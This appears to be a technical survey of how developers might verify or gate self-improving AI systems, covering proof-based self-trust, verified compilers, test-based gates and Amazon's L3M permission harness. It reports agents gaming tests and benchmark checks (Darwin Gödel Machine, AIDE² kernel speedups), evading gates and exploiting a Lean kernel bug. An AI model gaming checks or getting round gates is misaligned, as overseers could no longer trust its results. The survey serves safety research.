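For a machine to keep improving itself, its successors should also rewrite themselves based on proofs, so the machine needs some reason to trust those proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) examined this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

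Their simplified agent has a default action. An untrusted component can suggest a different action, together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. An outside observer can easily argue that this agent never does worse than its default, because it departs from the default only when it has a proof, and whatever it proves is true.

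The agent itself can't use the last part of that argument. Let *T* be the set of axioms and rules that both the agent and its successor use. To trust the successor's proofs in general, the agent would have to prove the following in *T*, for every statement φ:

if T proves φ, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. If a theory T that includes basic arithmetic proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. If T proved this implication for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. A consistent agent therefore can't use this argument to justify a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even when the successor is obviously safe.

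If the designer adds trust in the successor as an axiom, the agent can put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a button at some point. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting seems fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

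In one partial solution, the agent starts with a strong theory and gives each successor a slightly weaker one, which the stronger theory can prove reliable. But an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites this way. A more promising approach uses an endless sequence of theories, where an agent using one theory can trust the next on statements of a restricted form, such as "for every time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*", provided that a program could check the condition for any given *t*. Safety properties have this form, so the restriction may not matter much for safety. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

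Such ideas have been hard to put into practice. Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked on verified compilers, led an attempt to implement one partial solution for toy agents in a proof-checking program. He told Creighton (2019, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*) that the work was a massive undertaking and had produced much of the necessary groundwork.

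Fallenstein and Soares conclude that Gödel machines face the same obstacle, but Schmidhuber points out that some target theorems have short proofs, for example when pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward. Both can be right, because the machine can prove, without relying on any future proofs, that pressing the lever now is better than waiting. The obstacle affects rewrites whose value depends on what later versions will prove, and an agent that keeps improving itself would need many of those.

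### Rice's theorem and self-modification

Rice's theorem is the 1953 result that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, when some programs have that property and others lack it.

Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given program will ever delete a certain log. For any program *x* that has no access to the log, we could write a new program that runs *x* and then deletes the log. The new program deletes the log if and only if *x* finishes. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

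*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Under certain conditions on how programs modify themselves, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification preserves its safety status, so that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

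This conclusion goes further than the theorem. If Φ replaced every program with the same unsafe one, the theorem's conditions would hold, but it would be easy to predict that any safe program was about to become unsafe. The broader point is still sound, because a harmless program can contain the code of any other program as its next version. Deciding whether that next version is safe is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe.

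Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to follow everything the first one does would be equally hard to verify. The paper also states that no algorithm can certify in advance that all self-modifying systems will stay safe, but that this doesn't make such systems unsafe.

### Refusing changes without a proof

Rice's theorem applies to an algorithm that must give the right answer for every program. A gate doesn't have to do that, because it can reject any change that lacks a checkable proof of safety.

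| Proposed change | Valid proof supplied? | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | yes | accept | the system improves |
| Safe | no | refuse | the system loses an improvement |
| Unsafe | no, because none exists | refuse | the old version stays |

The last row assumes that the axioms are true, the specification is right and the checker works. If so, undecidability means the developer has to reject some good changes, but it does not let bad ones through. The proposer has to find the proof, which can be extremely hard. The checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, so it can be a small program that needs no understanding of the change.

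Gumbau Mezquita objects to this approach, called proof-carrying code, because the system would have to refuse safe actions whose proofs are too complex and wait during each check. These drawbacks could be serious for a company that merges thousands of changes a day. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that nothing guarantees the repeated checks are correct in general. This is less convincing when the system only checks a supplied proof, because that is a finite, mechanical task to which Rice's theorem does not apply.

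A fixed checker also avoids much of the trouble with Löb's theorem. If the same checker examines every change and no change can replace it, nobody has to prove in advance that later versions will reason well. Developers still need outside reasons to trust the checker, and the problem returns if the agent proposes a new checker.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, built a small example in which a gate lets a running program change the rules of its own programming language only with a proof that everything that already had a meaning keeps it. One change gave a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) became 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. The gate allowed it because expressions such as (+ 1 2) still gave 3. Another change would have doubled every numerical result. No valid proof could exist for it, and the gate blocked it before it took effect.

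Amin expects language models to propose the changes and the proofs, while only the checker needs to be trusted. The program can also change the gate's rules, but only through another gate one level up.

### A compiler that compiles itself

Verified compilers are the best working example of this approach. A compiler is verified if somebody has proved that, for every program it accepts, the machine code behaves as the source code specifies.

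The best known verified compiler is CompCert, which compiles C. Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2018) write that other researchers had systematically tested C compilers and found flaws in all of them except the verified part of CompCert. This is strong evidence that such proofs prevent real bugs. But CompCert can't compile itself, because its developers wrote it in the language of a proof tool, not in C.

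CakeML can. It compiles a language of the same name, a large subset of the established language Standard ML. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014), in *CakeML*, believed theirs was the first verified compiler to compile itself with a proof covering the result. They did it in five steps:

1. They wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, a program for building and checking proofs, and proved that it preserves the behaviour of every program it compiles.
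2. A tool translated this function into CakeML source code and proved that the code computes the same function.
3. HOL4 applied the compiler function to that source code. This produced a theorem stating exactly what lower-level code comes out.
4. The proof from step 1 covers every source program, so it also covers the compiler's own source. The lower-level code therefore implements the compiler correctly.
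5. Another verified translation turned the lower-level code into instructions for an ordinary processor.

No existing compiler translated the new compiler, so a hidden change like Thompson's could not have passed directly into it from an earlier one. Such a change could still have got in through HOL4, which is itself a compiled program.

Once one executable is proved correct, the correctness of all later ones follows by induction. Let *s* be the compiler's source code and C₀ the verified executable. Each version compiles *s* to produce the next, so Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ(s).

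- C₀ behaves as *s* specifies, by the proof above.
- Suppose Cₙ behaves as *s* specifies. Then it translates every program correctly, including *s*, so Cₙ₊₁ also behaves as *s* specifies.
- Every later version is therefore correct, however many there are.

Nobody has to write a new proof for each round. But compiling the same source again adds no new optimisations, and a deterministic compiler produces the same file each time. The compiler can improve if it searches for faster code under a time limit, because a faster version can search further. It can also improve if somebody writes a new source *s′*. The new source needs its own proof that it preserves behaviour, and a gate can require that proof before the old compiler translates *s′*.

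### What the compiler proof leaves open

Here, "same behaviour" means exactly the same observable input and output events. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a compiler that reuses parts of CakeML and produces machine code with the same events as the source program, if there is enough stack space, a kind of working memory. The 2014 CakeML theorem similarly allows the program to stop with an out-of-memory error.

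Neither result covers speed. In four small benchmarks, code from the 2014 version of CakeML took roughly four to seven times as long to run as code from an ordinary compiler for OCaml, a similar language. A proof of correctness therefore establishes that a self-compiling system still does what its source specifies, but not that it is getting better.

The trusted base is small. It includes the mathematical descriptions of the processor and the CakeML language, a little code for reading and writing characters, and HOL4, whose core is about 1,000 lines long. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, adds that people must judge whether the properties they proved mean what they think.

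Verifying the proof checker as well would help, but it cannot remove the checker from the trusted base. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that a bug in the checker might let it accept a false proof of its own correctness. *Metamath Zero* (2019) reports that a simpler proof checker written in CakeML could not handle many of the methods in CakeML's own correctness proof, which took about 14 hours to run. Waiting that long after each change would be a serious burden for an AI agent that makes many changes a day.

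CakeML's compiler now produces code for six kinds of processor, and it has become a base for other verified compilers. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) builds on it to compile Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code.

### A proposal to study self-improvement with compilers

*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, a blog post by a researcher who works on the verified code generator Fiat Cryptography, proposes a harder kind of verified compiler as a test case for AI safety. The compiler would compile itself repeatedly, search large numbers of possible programs in parallel, and carry proofs of whatever properties turn out to matter. Earlier verified compilers do relatively little search and use little parallelism. AI companies would have a strong reason to use such a compiler, since faster code means they need fewer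 chips.

The post gives two warnings about specifications that look complete. The first is that a specification may allow several correct outputs, and the choice among them can leak information. Suppose an email server may list messages in any order. It could list an employee's messages in one order if the boss's inbox contained a certain message, and in another if it didn't. Every list would be correct, but the order would reveal something about the boss's email. A compiler has even more freedom, because many different machine-code programs correctly implement the same source. If several customers shared a compiler, its choice among those programs could reveal one customer's confidential code to another.

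The second warning is that a server could always give the same list but take longer to answer when the boss's inbox contains a certain message. Even if the total time is constant, the server might write to memory on a different schedule, which another program on the same machine could detect.

In both cases the output is correct but noninterference fails, as it could have in Anthropic's reward code. A proof of correct output would not reveal the problem. This matters more for a compiler that builds its own successor, because the compiler makes every choice the specification leaves open.

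The post suggests giving the system a menu of safe, fully determined behaviours. The system picks one and keeps to it. Its author has used a similar method to prove that compilers do not introduce timing leaks, by requiring that secret data never influence the choice. This works well when somebody can define exactly what makes an option safe. Another example in the post is a menu of factory designs that all respect human rights, but nobody has formally defined that condition, as a proof would require.

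### Why "same behaviour" is easier than "at least as safe"

Compilers are unusually favourable for verification because each source program specifies what its compiled code must do. Developers can define "the same observable events" before a new version of the compiler exists, and the definition does not change as the compiler improves.

"At least as safe a model" has no comparable definition. Somebody would have to decide which situations count, which actions are harmful, and how to compare two models when each is safer in different situations. The proof would also need a mathematical description of the people and computers that the model interacts with. Requiring the same behaviour as the old model would not help, because developers train a successor to behave differently. A Gödel machine would not avoid this problem, because its designer would have to put the missing definition into the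 utility function.

A proof requirement therefore suits changes that should not affect behaviour, the same kind that TrainVerify's equivalence proofs cover. When a developer rewrites reward code to train a better model, no one can yet state the theorem to prove. A developer who insisted on a proof of safety would have to reject every such change. The self-modifying agents that researchers have built rely on tests instead.

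## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors: tests and statistical gates in place of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a test. The agent changes its own code, and the system measures how well the new version does on coding tasks. Later systems use stricter tests. Any test can give a wrong result, though, and this is more likely to happen at least once when an agent makes hundreds of changes.

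### An archive of agents that rewrite their own harness

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
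3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The score is a fairly soft gate, because a weak agent stays in the archive and keeps a small chance of becoming a parent. This turned out to be useful, since two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, one poor change made later improvements harder to reach.

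The model's weights never changed, and the agent could not alter the archive or the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues left agents that rewrite their own training code to future work.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. These scores are low by 2026 standards because the agent ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. The improvements carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one.

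Most agents took only a short test. On SWE-bench, an agent that passed a first check of 10 tasks attempted 50 more, and only the leaders went on to 200. On those 60 tasks, an agent that would solve 40% in the long run can easily score 34% or 46% by luck. The longer test matters because picking the highest of many scores tends to select lucky agents as well as good ones.

*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese overview of research on self-improving AI, reports that some versions scored well by defeating a check meant to judge them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the wider danger that the loop could amplify a fault over many generations if a benchmark leaves out safety.

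The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems from other researchers that change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine considers how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works.

### AIDE² and hidden tests

An agent that can see its score may find ways to raise it without doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls this a central failure of systems that repeatedly optimise code. The obvious remedy is to judge the agent by tests it never sees.

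The company Weco AI built AIDE² around such hidden tests. It published the first results on July 14, 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), and gives a full account in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a small model, with a fixed budget in dollars and a public score to guide it. It then hands in one solution per task, and the system scores each one on private data. The agent's grade is the average

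g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T,

where r₁ to r_T are the private scores on the T tasks.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. The rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade. The agent under revision can't change this rule, and the fixed budget prevents it from getting a better grade just by using more resources.

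In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. Those results are better evidence than the grade, because choosing the best of 100 graded agents slightly inflates the winner's grade.

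Srikanth and colleagues also tested for cheating on a kind of task the loop had never used. Each agent sped up GPU kernels in an isolated speed test, and the researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. The starting agent gamed the test in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the engineers' agent in 39%. The improvement over the starting agent is encouraging, but the final agent's lead over the engineers' agent is only about three cases.

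It isn't clear what caused the fall. Hidden tests may have been enough, since they gave no advantage to agents that only inflated the public score. But the final agent had also added a standing reminder to its own prompts that private data would decide its score. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 concludes that hidden tests and private scoring work better than instructions not to cheat, but AIDE² combined the two approaches.

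Even with hidden tests, a rewrite can win by luck or by suiting the selection tasks, because the outer-loop agent sees every grade and all 99 rewrites faced the same tasks. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison can derail the search, because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next.

The agent's code could also affect how the hidden scoring ran. One scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent contained a genuine fix for this.

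### A judge the agent cannot change

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose results can be checked much more reliably. Its agent writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The agent may rewrite its instructions, tools and whole method of working, but not the trusted runtime, a small fixed program that determines whether a proof counts.

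After each attempt, the trusted runtime combines the original theorem with the agent's proof and has Lean check them. It ignores the agent's report of whether it succeeded and rejects proofs with gaps. It also runs the agent's code in separate processes on a copy of the files, and reverts or rejects any change to the runtime's own files.

The practice problems get harder as the agent improves. The system retires a problem only when every agent tested in that generation has solved it. The replacement comes from the next level of difficulty if the best agent solves at least 70% of the problems at the current level.

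On 244 held-out problems, the first agent solved 12.7%, and the best agent evolved on the changing set of problems solved 45.1%. An agent evolved on a fixed set solved 32.0%. The comparison somewhat favours the changing set, because the researchers tested several agents from that run on the held-out problems and only two from the fixed-set run.

As long as Lean and the trusted runtime work correctly, no rewrite can make a false proof count as a success. But Lean checks only the proofs, so the system still compares workflows statistically, by counting how many problems each one solves. The success rate on the separate problems fell in some generations and rose in others.

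Few goals can be checked as exactly as a mathematical proof, where the theorem defines success in advance. Software tests are less exact because they cover only some inputs. A goal such as "a successor that is safe to use" has no agreed definition to check against.

For goals without a fixed right answer, some researchers let the evaluator change along with the agent. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the two evolve together so that the test keeps getting harder. This may prevent progress from stalling, but it complicates verification because someone must also check the changes to the evaluator.

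### How small errors add up

When no exact judge exists, developers can try to limit how often the gate is wrong. Suppose a gate has a 1% chance of accepting each harmful change, and its errors are independent. The chance that it stops all of the first *n* harmful changes is then 0.99ⁿ.

| Harmful changes proposed | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

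A gate that is right 99% of the time is therefore not good enough for an agent that keeps changing itself. A single mistake can also have lasting effects, because later versions build on it.

One solution is a fixed lifetime error budget, as in Lanotte's governor, with a smaller share for each change than for the last. With a total of δ, the share for change number *n* can be

δₙ = δ / (n(n + 1)).

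Since 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), most of the terms cancel and the first *N* shares add up to δ(1 − 1/(N + 1)), which never exceeds δ however many changes there are. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are not independent, so it never exceeds δ either.

Later changes face a stricter test, but they need only modestly more test tasks. Suppose the total error budget is 5%, and a new version succeeds five percentage points more often than the level it must beat. If the number of test tasks is fixed in advance, a standard bound shows that ln(1/δₙ) / (2 × 0.05²) tasks are enough to accept it.

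| Change | Share of the error budget | Test tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 738 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 1,540 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 2,444 |

The hundredth change's allowance is about one five-thousandth of the first's, but testing it takes only 3.3 times as many tasks. This is manageable when a task takes seconds, but would be prohibitive if each test required training a large model.

As with Uppaal's early stopping in ActivFORMS, a gate that accepts a change as soon as the results look good may accept it because of a lucky streak. An anytime-valid test keeps its stated error rate no matter how often the results are checked or when testing stops.

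One such test compares the old and new versions on a series of tasks and ignores ties. It keeps a running number that starts at 1, rises by half each time the new version wins, and falls by half each time the old version wins. If the two are equally good, the average result of a step is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1 times the previous number, so on average the number doesn't grow. It can therefore reach 40 in at most 2.5% of comparisons between equally good versions, because if more did, stopping them at that point would give an average above 1. A gate with an allowance of 2.5% can accept the new version when the number reaches 40. Nine wins in a row bring it to 38.4, and a tenth brings it to 57.7.

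### Two gates for changes to the harness

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a design that combines a total error budget with anytime-valid tests. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler gate and reports much more about what the gate accepted and rejected.

| | SEA | Self-Healing Harness |
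|---|---|---|
| What may change | the harness, and how often the agent uses each of several short strategy instructions | written rules for the agent's behaviour |
| What may not change | the base model | the model's weights, the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases and the record of decisions |
| How a change gets in | an anytime-valid test | replays of past failures and past successes |
| Limit on total error | a fixed budget, if the test's assumptions hold | none |

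SEA issues a certificate for every decision. Each certificate records whether the gate accepted, held or rejected the change, or found no solution, and how much of the error budget the decision used. An auditor can later review all the certificates.

The published guarantees behind SEA assume that the test data and the evaluator are independent of the agent, but an agent that evolves may produce both. Sengupta says nobody has proved the guarantees for such a system, though this does not show they are false. He calls it an open conjecture that they still hold.

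On 52 tasks from SWE-bench, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with the model GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with a GPT model. Each figure comes from a single run, so gains of four or five tasks could easily be partly luck. Sengupta left the gate for harness edits out of these runs because it took too long, so the results provide almost no evidence about how well that gate works.

SEA does have a sensible rule for tests the agent writes itself. When the agent is repairing a bug, its test counts only if the unrepaired program fails it. The official tests measure the final result and never guide the search.

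In the Self-Healing Harness, the agent writes a new rule after something goes wrong, and the rule applies provisionally while the gate evaluates it. Where possible, the gate replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions that had gone well on at least one measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failures, and no score in any replayed case may fall by 0.05 or more.

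Across 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Of the 383 rules that the gate rejected after replays, 211 fixed the failure that had prompted them but worsened something that had worked before. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The gate replayed at most two protected cases at a time, so it probably missed other harmful rules.

When replays weren't possible, the gate checked whether the failure came back in the next three sessions, and it had no protected cases to compare. In the four runs that relied entirely on this weaker check, the gate rejected nothing.

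The benefit to the agents is less certain. Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were individually statistically significant. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that accepted the same rules without testing them first, so some of the gain may come from the rules themselves rather than from testing them. The harness cost 1.72 times as much to run and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

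Rules that each passed the test could still do harm together. In one run, the agent performed better with the harness than without it by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks, but worse by 0.016 in the last quarter. Meanwhile, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted with one another or taken up too much of the model's context. A separate check replays stored failures under all the active rules at once, but it looks for drops of at least 0.05 in individual cases, so it could not detect a small decline spread over many tasks.

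The design also assumes that the agent is not trying to get round the gate.

### A claimed limit on gates that classify changes

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that one large class of gates cannot work indefinitely. These gates are classifiers, which look at some features of a proposed change and sort it into "safe" or "unsafe". Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts change number *n* if it is unsafe, and let tₙ be the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens asks for two things:

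- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, so the total risk stays bounded;
- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite, so the system never stops accepting improvements.

A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition but not the second. A gate with a constant 1% error rate fails the first.

The two conditions pull against each other when safe and unsafe changes look alike. A stricter threshold then keeps out more unsafe changes but also more safe ones. Scrivens proves that

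tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. If δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some *p* greater than 1, the tₙ also add up to a finite total, so the improvements eventually stop.

For example, suppose the classifier's scores for safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The best possible threshold gives:

| Chance of accepting an unsafe change | Chance of accepting a safe change |
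|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0087% |

At the last threshold, a million unsafe proposals would lead to one false acceptance on average, but a million safe ones would lead to only about 87 improvements.

The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the gate sees, and that the amount of overlap doesn't change much over time. It also assumes that the parameters vary continuously and that the risk shrinks in the way described above. Scrivens concedes that a classifier might meet both conditions under a slower schedule, such as δₙ = 1/(n ln² n). The number of improvements over any realistic period would still be small.

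The theorem assumes that the overlap between the test results of clearly better and clearly worse versions stays fixed, but running more tests on each change reduces that overlap. This is why the gate in the error-budget example could still accept good changes, even though its allowance shrank roughly as 1/n², which is fast enough to meet the theorem's other condition. More testing helps only if the tests measure the harm in question, because it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one if the two look exactly alike on every test.

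In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested 18 classifiers on changes to a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot past three obstacles. The changes were small random adjustments to the parameters, about 19% of which left the robot safe. None of the classifiers met both conditions. One accepted unsafe changes 37% of the time on average. Another, which retrained as it went, rejected every change after step 42. Two deep networks that classified all their training examples correctly still accepted many unsafe changes.

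These results illustrate the problem more than they test the theorem. At their normal thresholds, most of the classifiers had a roughly constant error rate, and any constant error rate above zero violates the first condition.

Scrivens's alternative is to accept a change only if the new parameters stay close to a version already known to be safe. If the robot keeps a distance of at least *m* from danger, and a parameter change of size *d* can shift its path by at most *L* × *d*, then every change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. In the experiment, *m* was 0.326 and *L* was 44.57, which gives a limit of about 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 changes, and none was unsafe. But Scrivens had made these changes about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers were tested on, and the gate accepted none at the original size.

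The method is harder to apply to language models because nobody has a practical way to calculate *L* for one. Scrivens estimated it for a model with 7.6 billion parameters while training a small add-on. Staying close to a safe version also helps only if that version has been correctly identified as safe, which Scrivens judged with a set of test prompts. The model passed every check with ten prompts, but with 50 it failed 20 of 49 checks and did not count as safe at the end.

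The result is a good reason not to rely on a single fixed classifier to approve an endless series of changes to a model's weights. It applies much less to harness edits, which are discrete changes to text and code, and to gates that can run new tests.

### What a certificate covers

Suppose an agent has passed through a series of gates with a total error budget of 5%. If the assumptions behind the tests hold, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted version really scores higher than the one it replaced on tasks from the same source as the test tasks.

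*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a similar limit in a different way. If proposals can refer to the gate itself, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Hiding the gate from the agent does not change this. A correct gate is possible when each evaluation has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, but it is correct only about the score it measures.

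Even that score gives little information about rare failures. An agent that solves all 52 tasks in a test could still fail about 5.6% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. If users bring different kinds of tasks, the certificate doesn't apply to them.

It also doesn't apply to behaviour the score doesn't measure. AIDE² cheated less as its grade rose, although the grade did not measure cheating on that kind of task. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, insecure habits persisted through further rounds of selection on clean tests. No one could have distinguished the two cases using a certificate based on those scores.

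## L3M: proven limits on what an agent's new code may do

Even without a test or proof that a successor model is safe, developers can limit what new code can access, regardless of the code's quality.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that proves some limits on what an agent's new code may do. An agent in L3M can write programs and add them to its own tools, but those programs can affect only what the agent already had permission to affect.

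The design assumes that an attacker has planted instructions in something the model reads, and that the model obeys them. Even then, the model should be able to do only what its grant, a list of permissions, allows. A person writes the first agent's grant, and agents can pass permissions on to agents they create.

### Capability tokens

An ordinary program can usually open any file its user can open. In L3M, a program needs a capability token, a value that names a resource and gives permission to use it. The file token lists the directories an agent may use, and the network token lists the sites it may contact. Every operation that reaches outside the program takes a token as an input, so a tool without a network token cannot even express a network request.

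When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the agent's grant and offers the model only the tools that those tokens cover. Only the part of L3M that defines a kind of token can create tokens of that kind, and a check during every build rejects other code that tries to.

Amazon's team wrote L3M in Lean, the language Li and colleagues' self-modifying agent used for its proofs. The harness, the theorems about it and the agents' new programs are all written in Lean. If a change to the harness breaks a theorem's proof, the new version does not build.

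### One program, from writing to use

Suppose an agent often has to collect the "TODO" comments that programmers leave in their code. Opening every file through the model takes many model calls, so the agent writes a program to collect the comments instead.

1. The agent saves the program in its own folder. L3M can undo this edit, so nobody has to approve it.
2. When the agent next starts, L3M checks the program's form. It must be a single expression without certain risky features. This check comes first because Lean source can run code while Lean is still processing it.
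3. Lean checks the program's type, which includes a list of the kinds of access it needs. The TODO program lists only reading files. If it also tried to fetch a web page, it would fail this check.
4. L3M confirms that every component the program names is on the safe side of its rules. The program can't create tokens or add axioms.
5. L3M compares the list of access with what programs may have at all, and with the agent's own tokens. If both allow it, the program becomes one of the agent's tools.

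The program then runs with the agent's existing tokens. It can't call a model or open a command line, and because it only reads files, it needs no review. A person can see what the program can access without reading its code. None of these checks would detect an error in how it counts the comments.

*Agent libOS* (2026) follows the same principle as L3M but checks each operation as it happens. *AgentCap* (2026) also checks at run time, using signed tokens, and reports that no attack succeeded on two standard benchmarks when GPT-5.4 was the agent's model.

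Like L3M, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's code before it runs, but it uses the language Scala 3. It can also require that a piece of code hold no tokens, so that the code can summarise a confidential document but can't send it anywhere. L3M does not yet track information in this way, so an agent allowed to read payroll files and contact a public site could leak the files to that site.

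### What the theorems guarantee

Most of L3M's main theorems rest on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs.

| Guarantee | Rests on | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path outside the agent's directories | the kernel | symbolic links, which redirect one path to another and which L3M checks only at run time |
| A new agent's permissions never exceed its parent's, and no agent can grant itself more | the kernel | permissions that a person adds later |
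| L3M creates tokens only for permissions in the grant | the kernel | forged tokens, which the build check prevents without a proof |
| A parent and the agents it funds can't exceed the parent's budget | the kernel | later loans and repayments, since the proof covers one round of lending |
| A program that L3M admits names only approved components | the kernel | what those components do, and how Lean processes the program |
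| L3M always reviews a tool if its effects can't be undone and no token limits them | the kernel | the quality of the review, and any setting other than the default |
| L3M can restore a file to its contents before a recorded edit | the kernel, and an assumption that Git returns the data it stored | anything that has already left the machine |

Under the theorem about permissions, every agent's permissions lie within those of the first agent in its family tree, plus the access added at each generation. This addition is needed even for the first agent's children, because a child gets access to its parent's own work, which the parent's written grant doesn't list. The theorem also covers cases where a grandparent gives an agent permissions that the agent's parent lacks.

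Budgets count model calls. If a parent with limit *L* makes loans c₁ to cₙ and has *a* calls left, the theorem guarantees that

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + a ≤ L.

For example, a parent with a limit of 100 calls that has used 10 can lend 30 and 40. It then has 20 left, and the unused calls still total 90. L3M would refuse a further loan of 25.

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones. Eisenach and colleagues built L3M with Lean 4.32.0, before the fix in 4.32.2. A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to depend on such a bug, but an AI system that writes its own proofs might find one. A separate proof checker did not have this bug, which is a good reason to use more than one checker.

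The compiler is another weak point. The kernel checks theorems about a function's mathematical definition, but the computer runs the compiled version. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-slicing function whose definition gave an empty text for one extreme input, while its compiled code gave the whole original text. The security company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean listed the compiler among that proof's assumptions, and L3M labels its theorems in a similar way. But L3M's own checks run as compiled code, so its trusted base includes the compiler even where a theorem rests on the kernel alone.

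The trusted base also includes the Linux kernel, Git, some small C files and the person who writes the first grant. Each theorem covers a single check. Eisenach and colleagues argue from the design that the checks together confine a malicious program, and they support this with tests, but they haven't proved it.

### Separation of duties

Permissions give little protection if one agent can both make a change and approve it. The usual remedy is separation of duties, which divides a task so that nobody can misuse it alone. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which reproduces a US security standard, the people who manage access should not also manage the audit.

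In L3M, an agent may edit a build recipe, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a fingerprint of the recipe, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, stored where no agent can write. Editing any of these cancels the approval. This is very close to the rule "no weight update runs on code that was not approved first", with the check made before the run. But as Eisenach and colleagues describe it, the fingerprint doesn't seem to cover other files that those scripts load, such as a settings file.

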